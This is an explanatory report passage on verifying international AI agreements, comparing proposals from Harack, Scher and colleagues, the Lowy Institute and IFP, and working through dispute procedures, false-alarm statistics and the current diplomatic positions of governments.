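The 2025 report by Harack and co-authors describes a two-part scheme. Single-purpose devices in ordinary data centres would gather evidence about what the chips do. A separate data centre, whose equipment both sides had verified, would analyse private data and release only the conclusions. The report also considers putting this data centre in a neutral location, which would make it harder for either side to tamper with the machines. But the evidence might then have to leave the prover's premises, which Cankaya's design forbids even for encrypted files.

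Harack judges that states can't verify rules about data-centre computing today but could do so after five years of serious effort. For a system that detects and responds to AI emergencies, the answer after five years is only "maybe". These judgements deliberately assume difficult conditions, in which training spread over many small sites works almost as well as training at one, algorithms improve quickly, and the rules may cover even secret military uses. Harack treats the choice of institution as a separate question, including whether an international one is desirable at all.

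Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, discuss three complementary approaches, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. Under an agreement limiting training runs, for example, inspectors could count the chips, a cryptographic proof could show that a run stayed below the limit, and network taps could record the data leaving the building. Combining methods would help if one failed, but it would also give the parties more to dispute, such as what an inspector saw or whether someone had tampered with a tap. Shih and colleagues say that some mechanisms are more mature than others, and that finding arrangements acceptable to both countries will take more research and testing.

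How strict these arrangements need to be depends on how much each state wants to cheat. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. If they are right, a verifier mainly has to reassure two states that already want to comply, which is easier than catching a determined cheat. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they argue that states can constrain AI development and deployment in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audits.

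### A council of two, or help from a third country

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a coalition of states under an Executive Council whose first members would be the United States and China. The coalition would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of California's threshold. It would also have to approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP.

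Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site. At the earlier figure of 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s each, 16 chips would take about 18 days to reach the lower threshold and five years to reach the upper one. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to the monitored chips at first. Protected mechanisms on the chips could later reduce the need for inspections.

Scher and colleagues keep the council small so that it can change the agreement quickly as better algorithms make any fixed threshold less meaningful. But while the council has only two members, neither can be outvoted. If inspectors accused China of an illegal run, China would help decide whether they were right. The draft partly makes up for this by supporting separate American and Chinese efforts to check compliance. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement doesn't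 yet exist.

*AI needs trust*, published in September 2026 by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that countries without frontier developers make better verifiers. A country with frontier developers could go easy on its own companies or use inspections to learn a rival's methods. Australia has no frontier developers, but its alliance with the United States means Beijing is unlikely to see it as neutral. The Lowy Institute therefore proposes that Australia contribute to a multilateral body.

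The precedent is the nuclear test ban. In 1996, a single state could block the treaty text because the negotiators worked by consensus, so Australia took the draft to the UN General Assembly. Australia now hosts 21 of the treaty's monitoring facilities, the third most of any country. AI may be harder for an outsider to monitor, because a country without frontier developers has fewer people who can recognise a suspicious training log.

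A state's own regulators could do some of the work. *Local detours on a narrow path* warns that Chinese regulators can lack the independence and power to enforce even national law consistently. But it cites civil nuclear power as a more hopeful precedent, where IAEA inspectors work alongside two Chinese agencies. Both agencies are within ministries led by the Communist Party.

### The proposals side by side

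IFP proposes an AI Verification Consortium (AIVEC) to develop verification technology rather than police a treaty. One of its projects would be a contest in which companies or national AI institutes each get a small cluster and sign mock agreements about how to use it. Teams would win prizes for breaking an agreement without being caught or for proving that a rival had broken one. The organisers would have to decide what counts as proof, so the contest would also test a way of settling disputes.

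| | Jointly verified data centre (Harack) | US-China coalition (Scher and colleagues) | Multilateral body with Australian help (Lowy Institute) | Contest with mock agreements (IFP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who records? | Single-purpose devices in data centres | Inspectors and chip monitoring | Monitoring equipment, such as power meters | The teams' own devices |
| Who stores? | Depends on the design chosen | The coalition keeps track of chips | Not specified | The teams |
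| Who evaluates? | Machines that both sides have verified | Coalition authorities, with separate US and Chinese checks | The multilateral body | Rival teams, then the organisers |
| Who sees the result? | The states in the agreement | The member states | All signatories | The teams and organisers |
| Who changes the rules? | The states | The Executive Council | Not specified | The organisers, with advice from companies and governments |
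| Who acts on a breach? | The states | The coalition's members | Not specified | The organisers, by awarding prizes |

The proposals give the most detail on gathering evidence and the least on acting on it. In both state-led designs, an accused state may also help decide the response. Under nuclear safeguards, the IAEA's board can escalate a case by reporting the state to the UN Security Council. The same arrangement for AI would be weakest against the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, because both have a veto there.

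Storing the evidence is a smaller problem if the parties separate it from judging the evidence. Cankaya separates capturing evidence from evaluating it, so the parties could replace an evaluator they distrust without collecting the evidence again.

A central body would still be useful for comparing sources. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, explains that the IAEA compares a state's reports with the findings of IAEA inspectors and with outside information, such as news and trade data. It does this for each state about once a year, which would be too slow for AI.

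Krawec examines 24 of the agency's tools and rates a confidential inventory of each data centre's hardware as hard to introduce, because no body has the power to demand one. Voluntary reports by developers would be easier. A public database of news, patents and shipping records would be the easiest of the three tools Krawec discusses in detail, as independent researchers could build it without anyone's consent.

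### When a sampled record fails

Suppose the United States uses Cankaya's system to check a Chinese data centre and challenges the record of an answer to a customer. The rerun gives a different answer, and all three clusters in the sealed room report the mismatch.

A stray bit flip in a chip could have changed the original answer. Engineers might have updated the software at noon but logged the change at one o'clock. Or the chips might have been doing something other than what the record claimed. Cankaya's evidence ties each run of the model to particular hardware and a particular time, so investigators know where to look:

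1. They repeat the rerun on other machines to rule out a fault in the sealed room.
2. They try the software versions in use around that time. If one gives exactly the recorded answer, the log had the wrong version but the work was otherwise as described.
3. If no version works, they find the first token that differs, put the recorded token in its place and let the model continue. If everything after it matches, a single fault is a good explanation.
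4. They check more records from the same chips, the same software and the same hours.

The second step needs a short list of permitted alternatives that excludes other model weights. Otherwise, the prover could train a substitute model to give the recorded answer.

In the third step, one altered token can carry at most about 18 bits of hidden information if the vocabulary has 200,000 tokens, which is harmless on its own. An answer that differs from what the model would produce in dozens of places is more suspicious, although a fault that corrupts the model's working memory can also change many later tokens.

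The fourth step relies on the different patterns that different causes tend to leave. A damaged chip keeps failing while its neighbours work normally, and a software error affects every machine running the same version. Failures that occur across many healthy machines, but only in one customer's jobs, would look more like cheating. But a clever cheat could imitate a fault. None of these tests reveals intent either, because an engineer who forgot to log an update would leave the same record as one who falsified the time.

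The parties therefore have to agree on a procedure before the first failure, when neither knows which of them it will embarrass. The values here are only illustrations:

| What the parties have to specify | Example |
|---|---|
| What starts an inquiry | Three failures among 10,000 checks in a month |
| What the prover must preserve | The machines, logs and stored data from that day |
| Deadlines | One day to supply the data, seven to explain the failure |
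| Acceptable explanations | A listed software version, or an isolated chip fault |
| Limits during the inquiry | More checks and slower network links |
| Who decides if the experts disagree | One expert from each side and a third whom both accept |
| How to treat unexplained failures | Each counts towards an annual allowance |
| What follows a finding of cheating | A fixed series of steps, from extra inspections to suspension of the agreement |

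Deadlines matter because a prover could otherwise finish a forbidden run while still disputing the first failure. Limits on the prover during the inquiry reduce what it could gain by delaying, but they also hurt an honest prover, so they should be mild at first.

### False alarms and excuses

Let G be what a state would gain by cheating and L what it would lose if punished. Suppose a cheat has a chance d of punishment and an honest state has a chance f. The honest state can expect to lose fL, while the cheat can expect to gain G − dL. Honesty pays better if

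(d − f) × L > G

False alarms and excuses both increase the penalty needed to deter cheating. False alarms raise f, which makes honesty less rewarding, and excuses lower d, which makes cheating safer.

Suppose that one honest record in 5,000 fails because of a random fault, and the verifier checks 10,000 records a month. An honest prover will have two failures a month on average. If a cheat also falsifies one record in 1,000, it will have about 12, and if it falsifies only one in 5,000, about four. The verifier has to choose how many failures justify an accusation:

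| Failures needed for an accusation | Chance of accusing an honest prover | Chance of catching a cheat with 1 false record in 1,000 | Chance of catching a cheat with 1 in 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | over 99.9% | 98% |
| 3 | 32% | 99.9% | 76% |
| 5 | 5% | 99% | 37% |
| 7 | 0.5% | 95% | 11% |

If the verifier makes an accusation after a single failure, it accuses an honest prover in most months, and people soon stop taking the accusations seriously. If it excuses up to six failures, the more careful cheat escapes 89% of the time, so the penalty needed to deter that cheat is more than nine times what the cheat stands to gain.

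Across 100,000 accelerators, one false record in 5,000 would hide only about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP a year, which is too little to train a frontier model. The false records could matter more if the prover used them to smuggle out data.

An inquiry can do much better than a single threshold. Suppose three failures lead to 100,000 more checks, and the verifier makes an accusation only if at least 30 of those fail. An honest prover would average 20 failures in the second round and the careful cheat 40. Over both rounds, the chance of accusing the honest prover falls to about 0.7%, while the chance of catching the cheat is 73%. The penalty now has to be only 1.4 times the gain. This requires more checking, since an honest prover would face the second round in about a third of months.

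The calculation assumes that faults occur independently, but a software error could make thousands of honest records fail on the same day, so investigators have to look for a common cause before they count failures. A prover could also keep careless logs deliberately to hide false records among genuine mistakes. An agreement should therefore limit the total number of failures, whatever their cause, and require more inspections of any prover that exceeds the limit.

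### If leaders explain a breach away

Even when monitoring works and produces a correct finding, people may fail to act on it. A president might accept a rival's weak excuse to save a trade deal, or because admitting the breach would require a response that voters don't want. Plan A's list of ways it could fail includes many such failures. Regulators might defer to the companies they oversee, officials might approve safety arguments whose risks they underestimate, or a leader might decide it is time to race ahead.

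In 1992, the IAEA found evidence that North Korea had produced more plutonium than it had declared. North Korea refused a special inspection, and the agency reported the country to the Security Council in 1993. North Korea still tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

But the evidence helped bring about a 1994 deal that froze North Korea's plutonium production for about eight years. Public evidence can also make an excuse harder to maintain. In 1983, American satellites found a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty didn't allow one. The Soviet government insisted for years that the radar was for tracking spacecraft. The United States made its removal a condition for a new treaty on strategic weapons, and in 1989 the Soviet foreign minister admitted that the radar violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

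A visible breach of an AI agreement would likewise give others more options. A rival could resume its own development without taking the blame for ending the agreement. Allies could join sanctions, and chip suppliers would have a reason to stop deliveries. Signed records would be especially useful because a government can show them to others, whereas evidence from a spy may be impossible to publish without exposing the source.

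The parties can also decide on some responses in advance, which leaves leaders less room to make excuses. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) proposes a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes that doesn't depend on trust. Plan A goes further by putting each side's newest computers on territory the other can reach. A state that broke the agreement would risk losing the computers it needed to benefit from the breach.

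Such threats are themselves dangerous, because a false alarm could lead to the destruction of an honest state's data centres. Reversible steps, such as slowing network links or halting chip deliveries, seem better suited to an automatic response.

Political hesitation also raises the penalty needed to deter the careful cheat in the earlier calculation. If leaders acted on only half of the accusations, that penalty would double, from 1.4 to 2.8 times the gain. The objection is therefore a good reason to want stronger evidence and agreed responses, but it doesn't make evidence useless.

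### Where governments stand

On November 23, 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, backed by credible and independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he spoke at the close of an AI safety summit in Barbados. He also asked for independent ways to evaluate powerful AI systems and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. According to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026), he suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements.

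The next day, in a nonbinding call to the Security Council, Guterres said that countries should agree on common methods to evaluate and verify risks, and that companies that build AI systems must be held accountable. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) says he referred to two existing UN initiatives, a dialogue in which every country has a voice and a scientific panel that provides them all with the same evidence.

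Participants at the Barbados summit also proposed shared regional pools of GPUs to give more countries basic computing power. Harack considers agreements to pool resources already verifiable, because the institutions that manage them normally give members enough information to detect misuse. A shared pool could therefore be useful for testing common records before anyone applied them to a frontier developer.

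Some frontier developers support the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, issued on November 9, but the leading AI powers do not. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026) lists the signers as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, ten companies including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, and four other organisations. More can join later. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that the signers promised shutdown mechanisms, outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents.

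The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the call, which sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The French safety group CeSIA says it is weak. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) states that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone, but a verifier would need a more specific promise to check.

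The US government has so far relied mainly on the voluntary White House accord with American companies. China announced an AI dialogue with the United States as a formal result of the presidents' May summit. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* noted that the US government had not yet issued a matching statement. IFP later recommended that the US government use the dialogue to develop joint guidelines on rapid gains in AI capability and to prepare verification measures.

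### Who would pay to build and test it

No government appears to have funded a body to build or test a complete verification system. IFP wrote this year that no organisation had a mandate to make sure the technology would be ready if countries needed it soon. AIVEC would fill that gap by setting goals, giving grants and running shared test sites. It would finish with a pilot data centre whose work outsiders could verify.

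Philanthropists could fund AIVEC without the government. IFP would still prefer government involvement, because officials can bring rival companies together, say what an international agreement would need to verify, and give others confidence in the results.

Equipment is one of the main costs. IFP says that a single advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack more than $3 million and a good test cluster tens of millions. It also cites an estimate of $37–50 million for a small, highly secure data centre. That facility would protect model weights from theft rather than serve as a verification site, but the figure gives a rough idea of the scale. One year of the expected penalties or profits in frontier AI would be far larger than that.

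IFP also wants DARPA, the US military's research agency, to build working prototypes. DARPA's predecessor did similar work in Project Vela, which developed ways to verify Soviet compliance with the 1963 nuclear test ban. If an AI agreement comes before the technology is ready, IFP expects intelligence agencies to do much of the checking.

Australia has most of the parts of a verification system, but no one is responsible for putting them together. According to the Lowy Institute, the country's AI Safety Institute has A$29.9 million over four years but no explicit mandate for verification. A separate office handles nuclear and chemical verification but not AI. The Lowy Institute proposes a joint research programme, which could test power monitoring in some of Australia's 160 data centres.

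*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* recommends starting with an incomplete system that has the legal authority to close its gaps quickly once governments want it to. The engineers need some political decisions even to start with an incomplete system. Amodo says it needs companies and governments to tell it which claims matter most, because some of its tools can check only one kind of claim.
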